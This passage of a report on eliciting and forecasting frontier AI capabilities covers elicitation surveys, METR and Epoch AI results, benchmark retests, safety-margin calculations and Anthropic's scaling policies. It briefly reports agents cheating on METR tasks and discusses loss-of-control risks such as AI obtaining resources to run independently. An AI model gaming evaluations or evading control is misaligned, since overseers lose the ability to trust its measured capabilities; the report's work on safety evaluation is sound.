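| Verifier trained on each step instead of the final answer | About 8 over an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 in programming | 0 | 80 |
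| InstructGPT (training to follow instructions) | Over 3,900 in following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute the paper estimates at $50 million, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. These figures exclude staff time, which can be the larger expense. The step-by-step verifier needed 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds per label.

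Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers tend to publish benchmarks on which their technique looks good, so the survey probably overstates the typical gain. The largest PaLM model had also seen too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. The chain-of-thought gains were smaller when the team recalculated them from a different set of models. Other biases may lead the survey to understate gains. Chain of thought helped large models more than small ones, so a gain measured on a small model may understate what the technique does for a large one. For many agent scaffolds the ratio is meaningless, because no amount of training would let a model without tools browse the web.

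The survey also offers little evidence on combinations of techniques, which matter most for a forecast. If five techniques each gave a 10-fold gain and the gains multiplied, the total would be 100,000-fold. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish well before that but had too little data to check. One case they include supports this suspicion. The developers of AlphaCode, a programming model, added six techniques one after another to a version with a billion parameters, and its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six steps slightly lowered the score.

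Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the survey into a trend over time. They estimated very rough rates of improvement and concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommend experiments that test how well enhancements combine, and that use benchmarks of dangerous capabilities instead of measuring compute-equivalent gains.

### A smaller gain from a better starting point

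In 2024 METR measured the effect of successive improvements to agents based on GPT-4. The 195 test tasks included programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions with a web browser. In a simple scaffold, the model before post-training completed 5% of them (±2 points). The post-trained version that OpenAI had released by June 2023 completed 30% (±6) in the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a reward model to choose among eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38% (±6).

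That last gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from about 0 to 16 points, so METR's work may have added nothing or twice the measured gain.

This result seems to conflict with a survey in which inexpensive techniques improved models as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, because the two started from models with different amounts of post-training. Many of the survey's largest gains came from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which had had little or no post-training. The comparable step in METR's experiment is OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, which also had a large effect. METR's own work began after that step, when OpenAI had already made the easiest gains.

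The units differ too, and a rough conversion brings the results closer. According to METR, OpenAI's 26 points were about as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues put the training compute of GPT-4 at about ten times that of GPT-3.5. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 26 points on these tasks, METR's 8 points correspond to 10^(8/26), or about 2 times the compute, and the top of the interval corresponds to about 4 times. OpenAI hasn't published either model's compute, so this estimate is rough. It suggests that a modest further effort on a well-prepared model added less than most techniques in the survey.

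METR lists reasons its figures could be too high or too low. It picked some groups of tasks because a similar agent could solve at least a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It also warns that dangerous tasks may be further from what OpenAI had already optimised for, which would leave more room for improvement.

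METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get once a model has been competently trained as an agent. This may often be true, but not always. Changing two scaffold settings later nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, even though OpenAI had strong reasons to train the model well for agentic work.

### Reasoning models and the rare large gain

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first of these, o1, almost a year before Epoch AI published *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. The paper estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It used an S-shaped curve, which allows for slower gains near the top and bottom of a benchmark's score range.

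On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1's gain was equivalent to using about 9 times the compute. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Epoch AI compared on science and mathematics tests, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10. The reasoning training probably took less than 20% more compute.

For Anthropic's models, Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to reasoning training and to longer reasoning when the model is used. Since the two factors multiply, a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. Someone who has only the older weights can get the gain from longer reasoning by allowing longer answers, but has to fine-tune the model to get the gain from training. The split is uncertain because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Epoch AI considers plausible but can't confirm.

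About one in ten of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 points. Scores rose a great deal in competition mathematics but barely rose in guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI thinks tasks with easily checked answers benefit most, because the training signal is clearer. If so, later training should add more in hacking, where a program can confirm success, than in laboratory biology, although this extrapolates a long way from mathematics tests.

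A forecast based on the 2023 survey would have left out reasoning training. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI companies frequently find improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes about 2 times, and very occasionally about 10 times. If the effects multiplied in full, three small gains and one medium one would come to about 3.5 times, and adding one large gain would raise that to about 35. The size of a forecast therefore depends mostly on whether a large gain arrives in the period, and the frequent small gains are little help in predicting that. Amodei was speaking of improvements in general, many of which can't be applied to a finished model.

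Recent work also tries to predict which tasks a model will learn to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) scored versions of two small models that different groups had trained further by reinforcement learning, eight from one model and ten from the other. Results from versions that other groups had already trained predicted the gains better than signs that the original model was close to solving a problem, such as its success rate or how likely it was to find a correct solution. Training is commonly assumed to help most where those signs are strong. The gains also tended to fall on the same problems from one group's run to the next.

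If this holds for larger models, a low success rate on a dangerous task is weak evidence that the model will remain unable to do it. The developer of an open model could learn more by testing the fine-tuned versions that others have already published. Both models in the study had only 1.5 billion parameters, though, and the training was for reasoning problems with checkable answers.

### Testing the same weights again

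The most direct way to see what later techniques add is to retest an old model with them. A well-known example comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source Python software and are graded with tests they haven't seen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on the easier Lite version ranged from 2.7%, with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text for the model, to 28.3% with a later one, CodeR. OpenAI concluded that developers must repeat their evaluations even after training ends, because outsiders keep improving the software around a model.

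The tenfold rise is an imperfect measure of F − A. The 2.7% came from a simple first attempt, so part of the increase came from making up the original test's shortfall, T − S. A re-test isolates the effect of later techniques only if the first test used the best methods available at the time. OpenAI also doesn't say which of the several dated versions of GPT-4 produced each score.

The tasks have to stay the same as well. When OpenAI had software developers screen SWE-bench for unfair tests and unclear instructions, they rejected 68.3% of the tasks they examined. GPT-4o then scored 33.2% on the resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Neither the model nor the best scaffold had improved, but someone who compared only the two scores could have attributed the gain to a better technique.

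Few of the newer re-tests report what a forecaster needs. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the benchmark, reports that Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits on 12 February 2026 and ran key models again. The page reports that the models' performance improved significantly, but it doesn't give the scores before and after or separate the effects of the three changes. The re-test of GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because OpenAI reported both scores and what it had changed.

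Stronger models can also improve the performance of older ones. Anyone who keeps a copy of a model published today can ask each new generation of models to write a better scaffold for it, as Qian and colleagues did for GPT-5.4-mini. A trend based on techniques that people invented in 2023 does not include these gains.

### A forecast that can be checked

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, allowing 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The low-elicitation forecast used only these results, while the high-elicitation forecast added the best scores on public leaderboards.

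Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored about 29 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in the best public scaffold (62.2%) than in the simple one (about 33%). Two releases in 2024 shared that name, so if the two tests used different releases, some of the difference could come from the newer model.

To predict later scores, Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line from release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score. On past data for 38 models, the typical error for the leading models was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. Some of these checks covered only two months, so they are weak evidence of how well the method predicts a year ahead.

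The method predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast was too low. By July 2025, the SWE-bench team had announced a score of 65% for mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of 100 lines of Python. The team's "bash only" leaderboard, which runs every model in a minimal loop with a command line, is the closest match to the low-elicitation condition. Even GPT-5 Mini, a small model, scored 59.9% there.

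The high figure turned out to be an overestimate. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. The Chinese edition, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力*, says that the best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It also says that OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

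Those faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass them, a model could reach at most about 84% by solving tasks correctly, but the forecast used a ceiling of 100%. Models could still exceed 84% by recalling solutions from their training data, which OpenAI found was a growing problem. So the forecast may have been wrong more because its ceiling was too high than because its predictions about the models were wrong.

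The predicted gap between weak and strong elicitation was 33 points, but in the scores above it was about 16. The true gap may be even smaller, because the simple scaffold's score is seven months older than the best scaffold's. The most likely reason the gap was smaller than predicted is that developers had begun training models to do what elaborate scaffolds used to do for them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came mostly from before reasoning models and that progress might be faster than they predicted. It was faster with the simple scaffold, but not with the best one.

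Their forecast for Cybench, a set of security tasks, was 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high, a much smaller gap. They said the gap was smaller because far less effort had gone into improving agents for Cybench. A small difference between published scaffolds can therefore mean that few people have tried to improve them, which is likely for many tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Separating new techniques from new models

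The trend in benchmark scores is not a reliable estimate of the gain to expect from later techniques. Each new point usually reflects both a new model and new techniques, so the trend doesn't show how much of a rise someone with only the old weights would have gotten. Epoch AI's review of SWE-bench Verified concludes that the scaffold determines the score as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

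Estimates of general progress in AI software have the same problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this progress by how much less training compute a given capability takes, and its examples include better filtering of training data, which can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a commenter points out that later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, to be tuned to the benchmarks and to have seen the test questions. The reply is that reasoning training is part of algorithmic progress. That is reasonable for measuring how fast the field moves, but testers of a model whose weights are already public need to know whether someone could apply the same training to those weights.

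A developer can separate the two effects by running the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds, with the same tasks and token budget. These are invented results:

| | Last year's best scaffold | This year's best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 32% | 42% |
| This year's model | 45% | 65% |

The published scores would show a rise from 32% to 65%, or 33 points. The new scaffold would have added only 10 points to last year's model, but it added 20 to the new one, perhaps because the new model uses the new tools better. The developer could therefore reasonably expect next year's techniques to add at least 10 points to the new model, and 20 would not be surprising.

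The comparison should also include any fine-tuning methods that appeared during the year, if the specified actor could use them. Developers can always run the comparison on their own old weights. Outside testers need the provider to keep the exact version available, and Starace notes that testers can't pin Google's preview models to a fixed version. One comparison covers only one year, which may not have included a large gain like the one from reasoning training. Developers who repeat the comparison for several old models can use the range of past gains to set the safety margin, and the largest gain is a better guide to what could go wrong than the average.

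## Setting the safety margin and the date of the next test

By this stage a developer has a measured score with an interval around it, a second team's result, and some record of how much later techniques improved older models. The developer has to combine these into one figure to compare with the capability threshold. The same calculation gives the date by which it needs to test again.

### The calculation

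In this invented example, testers measure a time horizon of 6 hours, and the upper end of the 95% interval is 12 hours. A second team's work suggests that a better agent would reach 1.3 times that horizon. Re-tests of older models suggest that new techniques will multiply the horizon by 1.5 over six months. The developer judges that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 20 hours.

The developer wants to be confident that the model is below the threshold, so it starts from the upper end of the interval:

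12 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 23.4 hours.

That is above 20, so the developer can't wait six months for the next test. If the gains arrive at a steady rate, three months bring a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22:

12 × 1.3 × √1.5 ≈ 19.1 hours.

The model passes for three months, and the bound reaches 20 hours after about 3.7.

The developer needs the result of the next test by then, so it has to start testing earlier. METR's 2024 example protocol, which covered harm from AI systems acting on their own, allowed about a month for a test. A developer that started a month-long test after three months would finish after four, when the bound had already reached 20.4 hours. If it also needed two weeks to strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, it would have to start testing a little over two months after the first result.

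A more precise measurement can allow more time before the next test. If the upper end of the interval were 10 hours instead of 12, the six-month bound would be 19.5 hours and the model would pass. Under METR's protocol, testers repeat all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. They also have to correct for early stopping, because a team that checks after every round and stops at the first favourable result will pass too many models. But repetition reduces only the noise between runs. In METR's later measurements, much of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, which testers can reduce only by adding more tasks.

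### Why the metric must be continuous

If a test reports only "pass" or "fail", the developer has no score to multiply by a safety factor. A model that barely fails gets the same result as one that fails badly, so nobody can tell how much margin is left or how fast it is shrinking.

METR's 2024 protocol shows one way to build a continuous score. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person, and each level covers times four times as long as the level below. Testers average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get L. The horizon in hours is

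H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, an agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and 0 on the last two. These rates add up to an L of 3.34, which corresponds to a horizon of 1.7 hours. Each extra point of L multiplies the horizon by four, so a developer can state a margin as a multiple of the horizon and plot L against compute or elicitation effort.

METR rejected a threshold based on whether the model ever succeeds at a task. Such a result depends heavily on luck, and a developer could rerun the test until it got the answer it wanted.

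The protocol then sets thresholds for actions such as keeping the weights, deploying the model or training a larger one. Each threshold depends on three judgements: what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, how likely an agent with a given score is to cause one, and how much the score could rise through further training or elicitation. METR gave a risk below 1% over a developer's lifetime as an example of a tolerable level, and noted that this is much higher than most industries accept.

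METR had no full mapping from scores to safeguards it felt able to defend, and offered only a cautious bound. It thought that if the horizon was below 1 hour, none of these actions was likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in effective compute.

Leading models passed that bound long ago. METR used a somewhat different method to measure 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and at least 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes to study other questions inside AI companies, including whether their agents could get away with serious harm. The 2024 bound is still a good example of how to state a margin, because METR gave a score, an allowance for growth and the risk it thought would remain.

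METR also explained that it asked for only 95% confidence because most of the doubt is about where the threshold should be, so a stricter interval would add little. In the invented example, the model would fail today if the threshold were 15 hours, because 12 × 1.3 is already 15.6, but it would pass for the full six months if the threshold were 30 hours.

### What is doubtful about multiplying

The 12 hours in the example is a pessimistic figure, while 1.3 and 1.5 are best guesses, so their product of 23.4 hours is not a 95% bound. Suppose the second team's factor could plausibly be as high as 1.7 and the factor for later techniques as high as 3. If the three errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, the combined upper bound for six months is about 32 hours, which means 23.4 is too low. Multiplying the three pessimistic figures gives about 61 hours, which is too high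 because all three are unlikely to be that bad at once.

The factors may also overlap. If the second team gained its factor of 1.3 from better memory management, and other people are about to publish the same improvement, the developer has counted it twice. With complete overlap, the six-month bound is 12 × 1.5, or 18 hours, and the model passes. Even without overlap, diminishing returns could make the product too large. But a new technique can also make an older one more useful, in which case the product is too small.

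Taking the square root of 1.5 for half the period assumes steady progress, but past techniques suggest many small gains and an occasional large one. If a large gain arrives in the second week, a three-month interval gives hardly more protection than a six-month one. A developer therefore needs to watch for particular events as well as test at fixed intervals.

### A real calculation from 2025

METR published a calculation of this kind in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It forecast how capable OpenAI's models could become over the following six months, through new training as well as new techniques. METR was concerned about two dangers, AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that can obtain and defend the resources to run independently of people.

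The measured horizon had a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times, and for each sample it estimated both the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's past models, then projected the horizon forward. It started each projection 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound.

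This method is better than multiplying fixed factors because it includes the uncertainty in the growth rate, but it still depends on how METR scored the runs. METR counted 14 runs with unambiguous cheating as failures. When it counted successful cheating as success and dropped seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper end of 17.4 hours. Growth of only 15% would take that upper end past the 20-hour bound. METR had good reasons to prefer its main figure, since cheating isn't the skill it wanted to measure and it had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs. It also thought the higher figure was still far from concerning. But the 13-hour forecast makes the 20-hour bound look more secure than it was.

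METR judged that 20 hours was below the level needed for either danger, partly because agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tasks. It didn't say how many hours would be enough, so readers can't calculate how much margin remained. The forecast also assumed no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute. METR's next evaluation report on an OpenAI model covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended too heavily on how METR treated cheating to show whether the forecast held.

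### Ways to state a margin

| Margin stated in | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Score points | Testers measure them directly | Ten points may be easy to gain at one level and hard at another, and no score can exceed 100% |
| Time horizon | The margin is a simple multiple, in units of human work | Human hours are a rough guide to difficulty and danger, and long tasks are scarce |
| Effective compute | A developer can schedule a test before each increase in training | It misses gains from later techniques unless someone converts them, and outsiders can't check it |
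| Calendar time | Anyone can check it, and it allows for other people's progress | Progress may speed up without warning |
| A lower warning threshold | A developer can commit to one number in advance | Readers can't judge the number without the calculation behind it |

If the margin is measured in score points, a developer can also build it into the scoring rule. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten.

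Working the same calculation backwards gives a lower warning threshold. In the invented example, this is 20 / (1.3 × 1.5), or about 10.3 hours, so a developer that tests every six months should raise the alarm when the upper end of the interval passes that figure. A developer that gets a new result every three months can wait until the upper end passes 12.6 hours.

A safety margin measured in effective compute works well for a model still in training, because the developer decides how much compute to add. It works less well for gains from later techniques, because estimates of their compute-equivalent gain are so unreliable.

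METR also found that its own reports relied on a circular definition. They had concluded that "incremental development" was safe, meaning an improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but a developer can't know whether a new model falls within that limit until someone has measured its capabilities. METR decided to define future forecasts by inputs such as calendar time or compute instead. A developer can do the same by calculating the margin in time horizon and then publishing a date, or an amount of further training, after which the result expires.

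### Where the margin enters a safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a safety case, or structured argument for safety, for a model that is too weak to add much to the danger of cyber attacks. Its main steps, from the conclusion down to the evidence, are:

1. Deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model doesn't significantly help people carry out known kinds of attack, and it creates no danger from new kinds.
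3. In particular, it can't raise a technical person without security training to the level of a security apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
4. On two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, it scores no higher than apprentices do.
5. The testers elicited its capabilities as fully as the risk requires.

The margin belongs in step 4. Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", objections that would break the argument if they held, and answer two of them with conservative thresholds. The first is that developers can't see every improvement others make to a model, because some people keep theirs secret. The second is that a state may hold private data on software flaws and could train the model better than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues don't say how conservative the threshold should be. Under the template as written, a model that scores just below the apprentices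 passes, even though a small later gain would put it above them. A developer using the template would have to set the pass mark below the apprentices' score by at least the elicitation gap it expects.

A low pass mark can correct for a test score that understates what a model can do, but it does little about several other problems. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks at which the model is bad. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the tests leave them out. A new kind of attack may do harm before monitoring detects it, and a developer may be unwilling to withdraw a profitable model even if its plan requires this.

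In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a fragment of the template with seven components, all of which must hold, and calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If six components reach that level but the claim about elicitation reaches only 80%, confidence in the whole falls to about 77%. Several independent arguments for the same conclusion would lower the requirement.

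Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each objection was to hold before any further work to answer it. They gave 62% for hidden improvements and 73% for attackers' private data. These figures deserve little weight because they came from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini playing experts of various kinds, and agreement among copies of one model isn't independent evidence. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to establish numerical confidence, and saw more value in the improvements that the exercise prompts.

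### Events that should trigger a new test

An expiry date allows for gradual change, but some events should bring the next test forward because they suddenly change one of the numbers in the calculation.

| Event | What it changes | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new technique | Gains expected later arrive now | A sample of tasks with the technique |
| Prices fall | The actor can afford more tokens and attempts | Longer runs and more attempts |
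| The actor gains new access, such as a fine-tuning service or stolen weights | The methods the actor can use | The training stage and the final test |
| The product gets a new scaffold, tool or memory feature | The gap left by the testers | The held-out tasks in the new set-up |
| The developer changes the model or finds a bug in it | The measured score | The whole test |
| Anyone releases a much stronger model | People can use it to improve scaffolds and training data for the old one | The search for a better scaffold, with the new model's help |
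| A real attack uses a method the tests left out | The choice of tasks and perhaps the threshold | New tasks based on the attack |

A fall in token prices is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. If prices drop to a tenth, the same money buys ten times as many tokens, or about 3.3 doublings of the token budget. A model that gains 4 points with each doubling would then score about 13 points higher.

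On 11 November 2025, OpenAI told METR which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final. A day later, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR based most of its report on results collected after the warning.

The developer doesn't need to run a full evaluation each time a new technique appears. METR designed its protocol to cost less than $2 million per test, but ten such tests a year would still cost up to $20 million. In the invented example, the bound before any later gains is 15.6 hours, so the horizon can grow by a factor of 20/15.6, or 1.28, before the margin is used up. If a new technique raises the horizon by 5% on a sample of tasks, the developer can probably keep the original test date. If it raises the horizon by 40%, the margin is used up, and the developer should strengthen its safeguards while it runs the full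 test.

To spot these events, Goemans and colleagues suggest following agent benchmark leaderboards, code repositories and new research papers. They also ask for written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline quickly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that it "may" test more often or change its alert threshold if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. The developer doesn't commit to any particular response or specify how fast is too fast, which makes the plan easier to ignore.

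### Why open weights need the largest margin

Re-testing gives little protection once the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight. Publishing the weights also prevents the developer from monitoring use and blocking dangerous modifications, which Davidson and colleagues argue may reduce the buffer a developer needs.

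The margin for an open release has to cover the whole period in which the model could still be dangerous. If later techniques in the invented example kept multiplying the upper bound by 1.5 every six months, it would grow by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, over two years. It would then be 79 hours, about four times the 20-hour threshold. To stay below the threshold for two years, a model would need an upper bound of no more than about 3.9 hours on the day of release.

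This may be too pessimistic, because techniques for improving one fixed set of weights probably run into diminishing returns. Defences may also improve, which would raise the level at which the model becomes dangerous. But the developer has to rely on these assumptions before releasing the weights, and it can't reverse the release if they prove wrong. Releasing the model through an API first would help, because the developer could spend a year learning what outsiders can get it to do while still being able to withdraw it. Even then, people with the weights would have methods that API users lacked.

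A closed model needs some of the same allowance because its weights may be stolen. The developer could scale the allowance by the chance of theft, whereas an open release makes unrestricted access certain.

### How wide the margin should be

A wide margin holds back useful models that are safe. METR's 2025 report considered time horizons doubling every four months or every seven. At those rates, each doubling of the margin means a developer's new models trigger the alarm four to seven months earlier. With a fivefold margin, they would trigger it 9 to 16 months before reaching the threshold. Repeated false alarms can also make people take the next one less seriously. Once every leading model triggers an alarm, as would now happen with METR's 1-hour bound, it no longer helps people tell those models apart.

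A margin that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because the model passes, the developer releases it, and the first sign of the mistake may be an attack. When the margin is too wide, the developer can see the false alarms and the problems they cause. A developer that adjusts its margin by experience will therefore tend to make it too narrow.

Suppose a false alarm costs $50 million in delay and a missed danger costs $10 billion. A wider margin is then worth having if it prevents at least one missed danger for every 200 false alarms it adds. But the developer bears most of the cost of delay and the public bears most of the harm, so a developer that counts only its own losses will choose a narrower margin than the public would.

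Much of the disagreement over the margin depends on what happens after an alarm. METR recommended very conservative thresholds for its 2024 protocol because it expected developers would usually respond to an alarm by pausing to run better tests, not by adding expensive safeguards against a risk that might not exist. A wide margin is reasonable if an alarm means a month of testing, but hard to defend if it blocks a release for a year. METR acknowledged that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wants, so independent experts would have to examine them.

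A developer can reduce the conflict by setting two thresholds, a lower one that requires more testing and a higher one that requires stronger safeguards. In the invented example, an upper bound above 10.3 hours would bring the next test forward. An upper bound above 15.4 hours would require safeguards at once, because the second team's factor of 1.3 alone would raise it above 20 hours. After an open release, the developer can no longer act on the higher threshold, so it has to apply the lower one before it publishes the weights.

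## What company policies, laws and published reports say

Outsiders can learn from a developer's published policy how much elicitation the developer has promised and how wide a margin it will keep. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, included numbers for the elicitation effort, the margin and the time between tests. A year later, Anthropic dropped the numbers for effort and margin and doubled the time between tests.

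### Anthropic's fixed margin

The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for any model that could do certain dangerous things, either as it stood or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, this elicitation budget would be less than $1 million for fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompting. The work had to use the best techniques Anthropic knew of. Anthropic noted that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove a model's refusals within this budget, so refusals couldn't exempt a model from the safeguards.

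Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold margin, meaning that a model would trigger a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

If that dangerous level is T, a model just below the alarm, at T/6, can grow fourfold before the next test, to about 0.67T. It can then grow by another factor of 1.5 during the test before reaching T. That 1.5 also has to cover any unexpected new technique. By the rough conversion given earlier, METR's agent work on GPT-4 was equivalent to about doubling the training compute, which would take a model from 0.67T to 1.33T. One modest improvement could therefore have taken a model that was due for a test past the dangerous level, although testing every three months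 limited how long the gain could go unnoticed.

Anthropic removed the 1% budget and the sixfold margin in October 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons: new research can make specific methods outdated, and the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict the right margin with confidence. Under the new rules, testers were to match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how later work would change the results. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing.

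Anthropic also fell short of its own rules, and its page of policy updates lists the cases it found in a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. The tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, so the company relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That may be right for the models of 2024, but leaving out chain of thought was not a minor omission, given the gain that Davidson and colleagues had estimated for it on some mathematics tests.

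Anthropic had good reason to distrust the number six, but its case for setting no number was weaker. This is because a developer that can't predict later gains needs more room for error, and outsiders can't hold a developer to an informal estimate.

### Matching a realistic attacker

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, has the most detailed elicitation rule of these versions. Testers had to show that researchers with enough resources to draw conclusions about realistic attackers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that jailbreaks and stolen weights were possible, so they had to test a model without the safety training that might hide its abilities. They also had to consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as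 little as possible.

Anthropic's testing had to support the conclusion that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined "widely accessible" as within reach of a moderately resourced group, without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It meant this allowance to cover people who fine-tuned the model through Anthropic's own products or stole it in the months after testing. The allowance leaves out much of what a state could do with stolen weights.

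Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model's effective compute on relevant tests was at least four times that of the last model assessed, or when six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the methods because it had no measure of their effect. If a model barely passed, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

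The policy also said that if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under this rule, a low score on a weak test isn't enough to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. But the chief executive and the executive in charge decided whether the evidence was good enough, and the board received their decision afterwards.

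### Reports in place of fixed tests

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective from July, sets no standard for elicitation and no numerical margin. Anthropic says it can't specify in high detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises instead to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish the evidence in Risk Reports.

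Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all models that were public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

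This schedule applies to reports, and a new report can rely on an old test. A reader has to check when each evaluation was run and what elicitation techniques have appeared since.

One of the new thresholds depends less on elicitation than the old ones did. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The speed of progress can be measured without finding the right prompt for a model. But this measurement may come too late to give much warning, so the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed.

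Outside review could make up for the missing elicitation standard. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, and it will ask them to publish their disagreements. It must complete such a review only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. A yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but that is weak evidence of how good its elicitation was.

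*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, judges that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. It adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes. That seems fair for the policy as a whole, but the new version also removed an elicitation requirement that Anthropic could probably have met, since basic fine-tuning and a test without refusals don't depend on what competitors do.

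### OpenAI's two levels

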